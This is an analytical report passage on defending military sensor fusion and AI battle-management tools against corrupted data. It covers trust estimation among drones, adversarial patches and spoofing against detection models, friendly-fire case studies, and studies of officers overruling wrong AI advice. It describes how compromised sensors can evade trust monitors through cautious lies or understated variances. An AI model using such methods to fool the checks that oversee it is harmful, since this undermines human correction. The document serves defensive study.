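Signing the reports stops the relay from altering them, but the relay can still drop them. If the model ignores missing reports, the opponent can exploit this by letting only low reports through, as with selective jamming. This works whenever at least one honest sensor misses the raid, which happens in 48.8% of raids with three sensors, 67.2% with five and 86.6% with nine. Extra sensors therefore help the opponent here. Counting each missing report as "high" would prevent this, but the centre would then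 launch more patrols by mistake when a link failed.

Other shared weaknesses are harder to see. Sensors may run the same software, come from the same manufacturer or take their positions from the same satellites. The 293 flights that broadcast false positions around Rostov had separate transmitters, but the spoofing misled them all. Peacetime records may not reveal such a weakness, because sensors whose errors have been unrelated for years can still fail together when an opponent attacks something they share.

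The same report can also reach the centre by two routes and count twice. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, guard against this with covariance intersection, a cautious way to combine estimates that may share data. For two estimates of an aircraft's range, μ₁ and μ₂, with variances v₁ and v₂, it gives

1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

estimate = v × ( ω μ₁/v₁ + (1 − ω) μ₂/v₂ )

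where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. If both variances are 1 km², the combined variance is also 1. Ordinary fusion would give 0.5, which is correct for two separate radars but overconfident if both estimates come from the same one. Covariance intersection prevents false confidence at the cost of discarding real information when the sources are independent.

### Cross-checks at sea

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, used recordings from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth to test fusion as a defence. The boat carries a radar, a camera and a receiver for AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. A separate model detects contacts (ships and other objects) in each source's data. The software then checks whether other sensors confirm a contact, whether the positions match and whether a ship's stated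 size fits its radar echo. Each check raises or lowers the confidence in the contact by a fixed amount.

Walter and colleagues measured the squared difference between this confidence and the truth, so 0 is a perfect score:

| Attack | Detection models alone | With cross-checks | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
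| Three false AIS or radar contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five false AIS or radar contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |
| Misleading patch, camera only | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Altered pixels in the combined image | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The cross-checks worked perfectly when a single false contact appeared on only one sensor. They did much worse with three or five false contacts, probably because false AIS and radar contacts could confirm each other. The abstract's "up to 100%" reduction for spoofing applies only to a single false contact.

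In the last row, the sensors share a point of failure because the software puts the radar, AIS and camera displays into one image, which all three detection models read. An attacker who altered that image could create false AIS and radar contacts together. Compressing the image, which blurs small changes, worked better than the cross-checks, but Walter and colleagues warn that it can also erase distant ships.

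An air operations centre would find it hard to copy this design. The software treats a contact as suspect if radar should confirm it but doesn't, and Walter and colleagues note that a stealthy ship could also go unconfirmed. A hostile aircraft is likely to have its transponder off and may be built to avoid radar, so a rule that rejects contacts seen by only one sensor would reject some of the aircraft the centre most needs to find.

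### Matching reports to objects

The software has to decide whether two radar reports describe the same aircraft before it can combine them. An opponent can exploit this step, and a robust average won't help because the software computes it afterwards. Suppose the software matches reports that are less than 3 km apart. A false report 2 km from the true position is combined with the other reports, and using a median can limit its effect, but a false report 5 km away matches nothing, so the software treats it as a second aircraft. In the drone network of Hallyburton and Pajic, any unmatched track from a neighbour starts a new track in the fused picture.

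Tracking software usually tests whether a new track is real by combining evidence from successive scans. Suppose a sensor detects a real aircraft with probability 0.9 per scan and picks up a random false echo in the same place with probability 0.05. Each detection multiplies the odds that the track is real by 18. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, four detections in a row raise the probability to 0.99. The test works against random echoes because they rarely recur in the right place, but an opponent can repeat a false echo in every scan.

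A second sensor that covers the same area and detects nothing multiplies the odds that the track is real by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. This doesn't cancel a false detection, which multiplies them by 18. The combined factor is 1.9 per scan, so the false track passes even odds after 11 scans. If a third sensor also detects nothing, the combined factor falls to 0.2 and the odds shrink with each scan. Refuting one false source therefore takes two sensors that report correctly, as in a majority vote. Hallyburton and Pajic (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Trust in Collaborative Multi-Agent Autonomy*, analysed tests of this kind and found them "significantly vulnerable to even small numbers of adversaries".

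A sensor's failure to detect an object is evidence against a track only if the object should have been in view. The software therefore needs data on what each sensor covers, and it often relies on the sensor's own description. A compromised sensor can hide an aircraft by reporting that the aircraft was out of view, which looks less suspicious than reporting that no aircraft was there.

### Estimating which sensors to trust

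If a few sensors are responsible for most of the false reports, the centre can try to identify them. In their 2025 drone study, Hallyburton and Pajic simulated up to 50 surveillance drones over a town, each with a camera pointing down. The drones share the positions of the objects they track, which takes less than 35 kilobits a second, instead of video, which would take nearly 500 megabits a second uncompressed. A drone that receives a report of a false object therefore can't check it against the video and has to compare it with what other drones see.

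Each drone estimates how far to trust its neighbours and the objects they report. In simplified form, the estimate comes from two counts, α for agreement and β for contradiction:

trust = α / (α + β)

If the counts of agreements and contradictions both start at 1, trust starts at 0.5. After eight agreements and two contradictions, it is 9/12, or 0.75. An object gains trust when trusted drones report it, and a drone gains trust when it reports trusted objects. Contradictions can count for more than agreements, so a drone loses trust faster than it gains it.

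In Hallyburton and Pajic's main test, 25 drones shared their tracks, and after 1.5 seconds an opponent began inserting false objects through some of the drones. The proportion of real tracks fell at first with or without trust estimation, but with trust estimation it then recovered to its level before the attack. With more drones compromised, performance declined steadily instead of collapsing, and trust estimation still helped. Accuracy also improved with the number of drones, in tests with up to half of them compromised, because more of their views overlapped. If only one drone can see an area, comparing its tracks with those of other drones cannot reveal false objects it reports there.

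Staff can get around the majority bound if they already have good reason to trust a few sensors, because those sensors can then outweigh a larger number of uncertain ones. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that misplaced trust can seriously weaken detection, especially when there are few drones.

Their fusion formula has another weakness, which they did not test. It weights each position by the sender's trust divided by the variance the sender reports, so a drone can gain influence by reporting a very small variance. Suppose two drones with trust 0.9 report an object at 100 m, and a third with trust 0.1 reports it at 102 m. If all three report a variance of 1, the fused position is 100.1 m. If the third drone instead reports a variance of 0.01, the fused position is 101.7 m. Setting a minimum variance for every sender would cap this influence.

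### One lie among many true reports

A compromised sensor can also keep a high trust score by reporting almost everything correctly. If it reports 99 objects correctly and hides one, the simple formula gives it a trust of 100/102, or 0.98. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method designed for this case. SABER detects repeated disagreement about particular objects and keeps a separate trust score for each suspicious pair of sensor and object. The lowest of these scores then limits the sensor's overall trust.

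Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles, one of them compromised. They compared it with MATE, an earlier method from Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, which pools all of a sensor's reports. Each attack concerned a single object and lasted ten frames:

| Attack and method | Attackers caught | Honest vehicles wrongly flagged |
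|---|---|---|
| Hidden object, MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Hidden object, SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Invented object, MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Invented object, SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE could hardly distinguish a vehicle that invented an object from an honest one. No earlier history contradicts an invented object, and the attacker's own reports make it more credible. SABER judges each vehicle without using that vehicle's own reports. When Liu and colleagues included those reports and kept the same alarm threshold, SABER caught 5.5% of vehicles that hid an object and none that invented one.

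SABER needs time and corroborating observations. An attack of one or two frames may end before the method responds, and an attacker can spread the evidence by switching targets. If only one honest vehicle can see the disputed object, it may be impossible to tell whether that vehicle or the attacker is sending false data.

### When nearly half the sensors are compromised

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, tested a method with a larger share of attackers. Their system, NeST-Bayes, trains a neural network to judge patterns of agreement and contradiction among robots, where MATE uses hand-written rules. The simulations had 5 to 20 robots among moving objects, and each robot could see only part of the area. The table gives the share of robots trusted by each method that were actually honest:

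| Compromised robots and their behaviour | Trust every robot | MATE | NeST-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15%, cautious lies | 85.1% | 83.8% | 86.5% |
| About 15%, aggressive lies | 85.1% | 93.6% | 98.8% |
| About 38%, lies chosen for effect | 62.1% | 58.9% | 89.1% |

With 38% of the robots compromised, MATE did slightly worse than trusting every robot. It also rejected 41% of the honest robots, while NeST-Bayes rejected 14%. The comparison may exaggerate MATE's weakness, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero to any run in which a method trusted no robots.

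The first row is more worrying for a centre that faces a patient opponent. The cautious robots added false objects only where their neighbours already seemed to support them, and hid real ones that few others had reported. No method reliably identified these robots. NeST-Bayes still removed most of the false objects, and 97.0% of the objects it kept were real, compared with 88.3% when it trusted every robot. A centre may therefore be able to remove most false objects from its picture without identifying the compromised sensors.

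In a simulated warehouse where shelves blocked many views, two of the five robots were compromised. Of the robots that NeST-Bayes trusted, 92.5% were uncompromised. But it kept only 85% of the real objects, and in an air operations centre each lost object could be an aircraft.

These results assume that the robots report their own positions truthfully, but an opponent who spoofs satellite navigation can also falsify a drone's position. NeST-Bayes calculates every robot's trust score on a central computer, and SABER relies on a trusted vehicle to combine the reports. An opponent who took over either machine could make the honest sensors look compromised, and would have as much control as one who took over a relay that carries every report.

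## What several decision-makers add to the problem

An air operations centre shares its tracks and assessments with radar units, ships, missile batteries and allied headquarters, many of which can act on their own authority. One false report can therefore reach several decision-makers who influence one another. They may count the report more than once, or respond to it in incompatible ways. An opponent who controls one of them can send false messages to the rest. Each may also leave the others to protect the data they all share. The theory comes from mathematics, simulations and civilian robotics. The two shootdowns described below are military cases, but both were accidents.

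### The same reports counted twice

Suppose two centres receive the same three reports in the patrol example, and an opponent has altered one of them, so that one is high and two are low. Together, these reports divide the odds of a raid by 4. Each centre starts from a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and arrives at odds of 1 to 16, a probability of 0.059. One centre then hears that its partner's evidence also points away from a raid. If it treats this as new evidence, it divides the odds by 4 again, and the probability falls to 0.015.

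That figure would be correct if the partner had three sensors of its own that gave the same readings. Here the partner has added no new evidence, and the altered report has been counted twice.

The patrol stays on the ground at either probability, but the lower one is harder to correct. From 0.059, one further high report raises the probability to 0.2 and the patrol takes off. From 0.015, the same report raises it only to 0.059. If the centres keep exchanging conclusions, the number of times they count the reports doubles with each exchange:

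| Exchanges | Times each centre has counted the reports | Probability of a raid | Further high reports needed to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.059 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.015 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.000004 | 8 |

Centres that multiply their posterior odds together also count the prior twice. If two centres each have posterior odds of 1 to 16, a single exchange gives combined odds of 1 to 256, or a probability of about 0.004.

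Centres that exchange raw reports can easily avoid counting the same report twice. They can label each one with its sensor and time, so that software ignores any report it has already used. This does not work if they exchange only a conclusion, such as "probability 0.059", because it has no such label and a third headquarters may already have combined it with other evidence.

### Two Patriot batteries and one aircraft

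On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the sequence from U.S. Central Command's summary of its investigation. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence headquarters, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the jet, made the same mistake and judged that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The headquarters then ordered the launch of two missiles.

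They were in fact all detecting the same object, but their agreement about what it was deserved much less weight than they gave it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a battery always recognises a real missile and mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000:

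| Evidence | Probability that the object is a missile |
|---|---|
| One battery reports a missile | 0.20 |
| Two batteries do, and their errors are unrelated | 0.996 |
| Two batteries do, and the second repeats the first's error half the time | 0.33 |

The two batteries were likely to make related errors because they belonged to the same weapon system and the second may have known what the first had reported. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators were fooled. It said that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol of MIT hypothesised that the errors had a common cause, a false missile target that two similar radars can produce when they track one target in the same operating mode. If that happened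 here, the second radar helped to create the error that it seemed to confirm.

The Defense Science Board was more concerned by its finding that the Patriots, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the communication links and the ability to match one another's tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". A mistake could therefore spread among neighbouring Patriot units with little chance of correction by other types of sensor. The board did not say that this caused White's death, and warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. It also found that the coded radio system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Central Command blamed a failed transponder for the Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado that March, which killed two airmen, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

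In a later accident, the correct information reached some people but not those firing. On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and the identification system had been unreliable for weeks. Observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

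An officer on the carrier group's staff then noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Even a prompt order would probably have come too late for the two jets, since the missiles left within about a minute, but the cruiser had also targeted a third. The investigators blamed several failures, including a false belief that the link and the identification system were working. More connections help only if the crews know when a connection has failed. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that American forces shot down one of their own F-16s on 4 December 2026, but the investigation into that incident is still open.

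### Combining estimates that may overlap

Headquarters often can't tell how much their estimates have in common. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a civilian study of drones, lists several causes of overlap: shared starting assumptions, views of the same object, a common model of how objects move, and information that one robot relays to another. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) point out in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* that keeping track of the overlap requires a central computer or reliable links between every pair of members in the network.

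Covariance intersection, the cautious rule from Hallyburton and Pajic's drone network, needs no such record. When an estimate covers several quantities, such as position east–west and north–south, a covariance matrix P takes the place of the single variance and also describes how the errors are related:

P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹

Here ω is again a weight between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary fusion adds P_A⁻¹ and P_B⁻¹ in full.

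Suppose one centre knows an aircraft's east–west position well and its partner knows the north–south position well. With ω at one half, the standard deviations are as follows:

| Estimate | East–west | North–south |
|---|---|---|
| The centre alone | 1.0 km | 3.0 km |
| The partner alone | 3.0 km | 1.0 km |
| Covariance intersection | 1.3 km | 1.3 km |
| Ordinary fusion | 0.9 km | 0.9 km |

In this case both methods put the aircraft in the same place and differ only in the error they report. If the two centres' errors are unrelated, ordinary fusion reports the correct error and covariance intersection overstates it by about 40%. With the worst possible overlap, the true standard deviation along one diagonal is 1.3 km, and ordinary fusion understates it. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the wider error as deliberate. Trumpf and colleagues proved that no other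 linear, unbiased rule that stays safe under every possible overlap gives a smaller combined error than covariance intersection. They extended an earlier proof to centres that each observe only part of what they want to know.

*State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method is so cautious because it treats all the data as totally correlated. For the raid, the same idea means taking a weighted average of the two centres' log-odds. If both centres start with a probability of 0.059, the combined probability is also 0.059. That is correct if they hold the same reports, but too high if the partner has three sensors of its own, in which case the probability should be 0.015.

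Knowing part of the overlap would help. Suppose the centre holds reports from sensors 1, 2 and 3, its partner holds those from sensors 3, 4 and 5, and only the shared sensor reports low. The probability of a raid is 0.94 if they count sensor 3 once, 0.80 if they count it twice, and 0.50 if they average their log-odds. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion without any knowledge of the overlap as a mature subject, and fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research.

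Covariance intersection doesn't protect against false data. The proof by Trumpf and colleagues assumes that both estimates are unbiased and that neither centre understates its error. A false report violates the first assumption, and a compromised partner can violate the second. Users normally choose the ω that minimises the combined error, as the maritime drones do. For a single quantity such as range, this gives all the weight to whichever estimate has the smaller reported variance. If an honest centre reports a variance of 1 km² and a compromised partner reports 0.01 km², the fused estimate is the partner's.

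### One false report, two decisions

Allies can agree about the data and still act differently. The centre launches its patrol when the probability of a raid exceeds 0.1, because a missed raid is 10 times as bad as a launch. Suppose its partner defends a city, where a missed raid is 20 times as bad as a launch, so it launches above 0.05. The true reports, two high and one low, give a probability of 0.5, and both patrols take off. After the opponent changes one report, both headquarters calculate 0.059, so only the partner launches.

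In Naveiro and colleagues' formulation of attacks on decisions, the attacker tries to make every gap in expected utility negative. To make two allies choose differently, the attacker needs gaps of opposite signs. At 0.059, launching is worse than staying by 0.41 for the centre but better by 0.18 for its partner. The attacker therefore has to produce a value between the two thresholds, and with three sensors, only the combination with exactly one high report does this.

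When no reports are tampered with, that combination occurs in 9.6% of raids. If the opponent can suppress one report, it occurs in 38.4%. But it also occurs in 38.4% of quiet periods without tampering, so the allies would be used to disagreeing, and a split would give them little reason to suspect an attack.

Whether the split does harm depends on how the patrols work together. If either patrol could stop the raid alone, the partner's caution protects both. If the partner's fighters rely on the centre's tanker aircraft for fuel, they may take off without the support they need. Talking can also make matters worse. If the partner hears that the centre sees little danger and counts this as new evidence, its own estimate falls to 0.015 and it stays on the ground too, as the opponent wanted.

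A common rule would prevent the split, though one ally would have to accept a rule designed for the other's losses. With uncompromised sensors, launching on a single high report raises the centre's loss by 0.13 per period, while waiting for two raises the partner's by 0.06. The total loss is therefore lower if both wait for two reports, but the partner would be exposed to more missed raids.

### Discarding the highest and lowest values

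A compromised headquarters can send false conclusions even if every sensor works. If the group takes a plain average of its members' values, a few extreme ones can reverse its decision, as in Kallas's sensor network without a fusion centre. Resilient consensus rules let the honest members reach agreement anyway.

A standard rule of this kind, mean-subsequence-reduced, assumes that at most F members are compromised. In each round, every member compares the values it receives with its own. It discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below it, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own and sends out the result.

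Suppose five linked headquarters estimate the number of hostile aircraft. Four honest ones say 5, 6, 6 and 7, and a compromised one says 40. A plain average gives 12.8. With F = 1, one round of the rule gives:

| Own estimate | Values discarded | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 5 and 40 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 5 and 40 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 5 and 40 | 6.3 |

The honest members can't end up outside the range from 5 to 7, because they discard any false value beyond it. The opponent still has some influence within that range. The guarantee fails if more than F members are compromised, so the group needs a realistic estimate of how many could be.

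The rule can fail even when each headquarters is linked to five others. Suppose two allied countries have five headquarters each, and each headquarters is linked to the other four in its own country and to one counterpart in the other. Every headquarters in one country estimates 5 aircraft, and every headquarters in the other estimates 9. Each then receives a single dissenting value and discards it as extreme, so the two countries never agree, even though no headquarters is compromised.

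Agreement is guaranteed if the network is robust enough. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of members that don't overlap, at least one group contains a member with r or more links outside that group. A (2F + 1)-robust network can withstand F compromised members, even if they send different values to different neighbours. For one compromised member, r is three. If each headquarters in the example had three links to the other country, it could discard one value, receive one false value and still have one honest foreign estimate. Allies whose networks meet at a single gateway would fall far short of this, as would the isolated Patriot batteries of 2003.

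Discarding extreme estimates is a poor way to detect something that only one member can see. Suppose all five headquarters are honest, four put the probability of a raid at 0.05, and the fifth, whose radar has detected the raid, puts it at 0.95. The other four discard its estimate in every round. Its estimate drops to 0.28, then 0.11, then 0.06, so after three rounds even the headquarters that detected the raid would keep its patrol on the ground. The rule works better for quantities that every member can measure, such as the position of an aircraft they all track.

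An American air operations centre works for one commander who can settle disagreements, so consensus rules are more relevant to drone swarms, or to allied headquarters that have no common superior or have lost contact with one.

### Who pays to protect shared data

When one centre spends money and staff time protecting shared data, other centres benefit too. Suppose two centres share five sensors, and each launches its own patrol when at least three sensors report high. For each centre's network an opponent breaks into, it can change one high report to low in the shared data. Protecting a network keeps the opponent out and costs 0.9 per period, in the same units as the cost of a patrol.

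If the opponent tampers in every raid, the missed raids and launches cost each centre 1.46 per period with both networks open, 0.72 with one open and 0.35 with neither open. Adding the cost of protection gives the following table, in which the centre's total comes first and its partner's second:

| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Centre protects** | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.62, 0.72 |
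| **Centre does not protect** | 0.72, 1.62 | 1.46, 1.46 |

Each centre saves money by leaving its own network open, whatever its partner does. If both do this, each pays 1.46, compared with 1.25 if both protect their networks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

The total cost is lowest when one centre protects its network and the other pays half the bill, so that each pays 1.17. Protecting the second network as well would save the centres 0.74 in total, which is less than it would cost.

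If the price of protection is below about 0.37, each centre protects its network out of self-interest. Between 0.37 and 0.74, each will do so only if the other doesn't, so each has a reason to wait. The best outcome in that range is for both to protect their networks, but self-interest leads only one to do so.

The centres' incentives also depend on what the opponent can do. If the opponent can change only one report in total, whichever network it comes through, protecting one network diverts the attack to the other, so neither centre gains anything until both have protected their networks. If protection adds 0.3 to a centre's loss, each centre's total loss is 0.65 if both protect their networks and 0.72 if neither does, but a centre that protects its network alone loses 1.02. Each is willing to protect its network as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Inspections would help by letting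 each centre verify the other's protection. They would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where a centre prefers to leave its network open even when it knows that its partner's is protected.

These figures are based on the assumption that both centres know how often the opponent tampers. If they disagree about this, or lose different amounts from a missed raid, they would have to negotiate how to split the cost. Adversarial risk analysis could supply a probability of tampering for each centre, but it can't ensure that the two probabilities match.

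### Air, space and cyber at MASH

The American MASH experiment of May 2026 is a public example of divided authority. For two weeks in Las Vegas, airmen and members of the Space Force worked through a simulated operation with software from six companies and one military team, while four allied nations observed. The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told Henley (*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*) that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber action, such as disrupting a satellite link or an enemy's computers. The manager prepares the options and presents them to the commander who has that authority.

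Three programs, built by different teams, ran in sequence. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the aircraft or other means that could carry out each action, and the third added the supporting capabilities the plan would need. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying the software also identified and categorised possible objects in the incoming data. One battle manager said a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking could complete five or six with the software.

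A false object at the start of this sequence could affect every later step. An air commander and a space commander might each approve part of the same plan, and their approvals would look like independent support although both depended on one mistaken label. They might also require different levels of certainty, so that one approved the strike and the other withheld the jamming that the strike needed.

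Neither account of MASH mentions corrupted data. The participants stress-tested the software's reasoning and looked for its limits, so they may have tried some false inputs, but there is no public evidence that they did. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a similar exercise in September 2026, in which a Space Force member led a joint crew. It covers workload, integration and purchasing, but not tampering.

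Academic research has mostly studied the opposite combination, corrupted data without divided authority. Hallyburton and Pajic, Liu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues tested simulated drones, cars and robots against false messages. Their experiments tested parts of the theory on repeated counting and compromised members with several defenders. But those defenders all shared the goal of an accurate picture, had the same losses from a missed object, and did not pay for their own protection. The claims here about the effects of differing thresholds and shared costs therefore rest on worked examples.

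Game theory would be a natural way to study several decision-makers, but an attack on even one is complicated. In *Dynamic Information Manipulation Game*, Liu and Zhu (2025) analyse a manipulator who controls what a single decision-maker observes at each step, but can't directly change the hidden state. In the patrol example, the manipulator could choose how often the sensors report high during a raid, but not whether a raid is coming. The decision-maker acts as if the manipulator didn't exist. Liu and Zhu calculate a limit on how much worse the results can become. With two decision-makers, the same false observation could affect each differently, and either one's response could become misleading evidence for the other.

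## Whether human review and testing would catch a corrupted recommendation

If false data get past every automatic defence, only the officer who approves the recommendation can still stop them. The U.S. Air Force relies heavily on this approval step. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the service's battle management experiments, promises that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". But officers can catch a corrupted recommendation only if they have time to check it, have evidence that the opponent hasn't also corrupted, and are willing to overrule the software.

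How much checking a person does depends on their role. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a person "in the loop" helps work out the decision. With a person "on the loop", the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. An officer on the loop therefore sees only what the software has already selected.

### What a second look can add

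In the patrol example, an opponent who suppresses one high report in every raid makes the centre miss 48.8% of raids. An officer who checks the software's calculation will find no error, because the answer follows correctly from the reports.

Suppose the officer also has a fourth source, as reliable as the three sensors, which the opponent can't touch. When the software sees one high report and two low ones, it recommends staying on the ground, but a high report from the fourth source would justify a launch. How much this helps depends on how often the officer checks the source and acts on it:

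| Share of cases in which the officer checks and acts | Raids missed |
|---|---|
| None | 48.8% |
| A quarter | 41.1% |
| Half | 33.4% |
| All | 18.1% |

The second row describes an officer who has time to check in half of the cases and is willing to overrule the software in half of those. If the fourth source draws on the same corrupted feed, the first row applies, however carefully the officer checks. Checking also increases false launches if the officer always acts on the fourth source, from 10.4% to 18.1% of quiet periods.

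### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on how Air Force crews work with such software comes from the three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments of 2025. In each, software companies and a military team built prototype tools, and battle managers used them on simulated problems in Las Vegas.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide what actions are possible, allowed and desirable against an object | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Plan a whole course of action |
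| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quality | Software errors "on par with human error" | Accuracy on a par with people | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the design of the first experiment, in which American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools, then similar scenarios with them. Since the assisted round came second, practice may explain part of the sevenfold improvement, but hardly all of it.

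The second experiment shows why time is a problem for the reviewer. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One person spending 30 seconds on each solution would need more than 50 hours to review one company's output.

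The software ranked its 300 solutions and, Collins reports, usually gave reasons for the ranking, so an officer could look at only the first few. But the ranking and the reasons come from the same data as the solutions. If the target is a decoy, all 300 solutions are wrong in the same way, and the explanation for the top-ranked one may still be coherent.

Officials differ somewhat on how good the solutions were. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. According to the official release, the software was as accurate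 as people. The release also includes an untested estimate that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

The 97% figure that Henley reports for the third experiment in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* comes from comparing the best tool with typical human performance. Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with unclassified substitutes for the data they were used to. Participants forgot parts of the roughly 20 pages of briefing documents. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could read them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational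 use.

The result therefore applies to software working from clean, carefully prepared data. A tool that retains everything in a briefing will also retain any false information in it.

None of the three official releases mentions corrupted inputs. The nearest thing was in DASH 3, where staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include weather. ExecutiveGov's account of the September 2026 event gives no error rates. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force was still analysing the data from MASH in July.

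Participants came to trust the tools more. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her response seems reasonable given what she saw, but people who have used a tool only with genuine data have had no practice in recognising when it has been given false data.

### How often people follow wrong advice

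Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future officers would overrule a machine. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 young adults from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

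The main analysis covers the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the young adults 18.2%. These rates are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, and their 95% intervals, 4.4 to 12.1% and 15.0 to 21.3%, do not overlap.

These percentages probably understate how often wrong advice overturns a right answer. The design would produce about 524 easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, and the study counts 516, so its count must include many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who began with the wrong answer, received the same wrong answer as advice and kept it would count as having resisted the advice. If cadets were right at first 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of their correct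 answers. For the young adults, who scored 52% in practice, it would have overturned about 35%.

The same problem affects the finding that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of these rounds. Most of them had probably already given the correct answer, so they had no reason to switch.

A rate of about 35% would be close to the one in a civilian study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), where people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was wrong and 48% of the time when it was right. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not reliably.

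The cadets' result is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain it, though they did not test this. But the conditions favoured the reviewer, because cadets formed their own view before they saw the advice and the picture they saw was genuine. An officer whose radar feed an opponent has altered may have no genuine picture to compare with the advice. The study's harder rounds, which hid one of the three features, are closer to that situation, but the analysis of wrong advice excludes them.

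Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible in general, but a system can pass every test and still give bad advice if someone corrupts its data afterwards.

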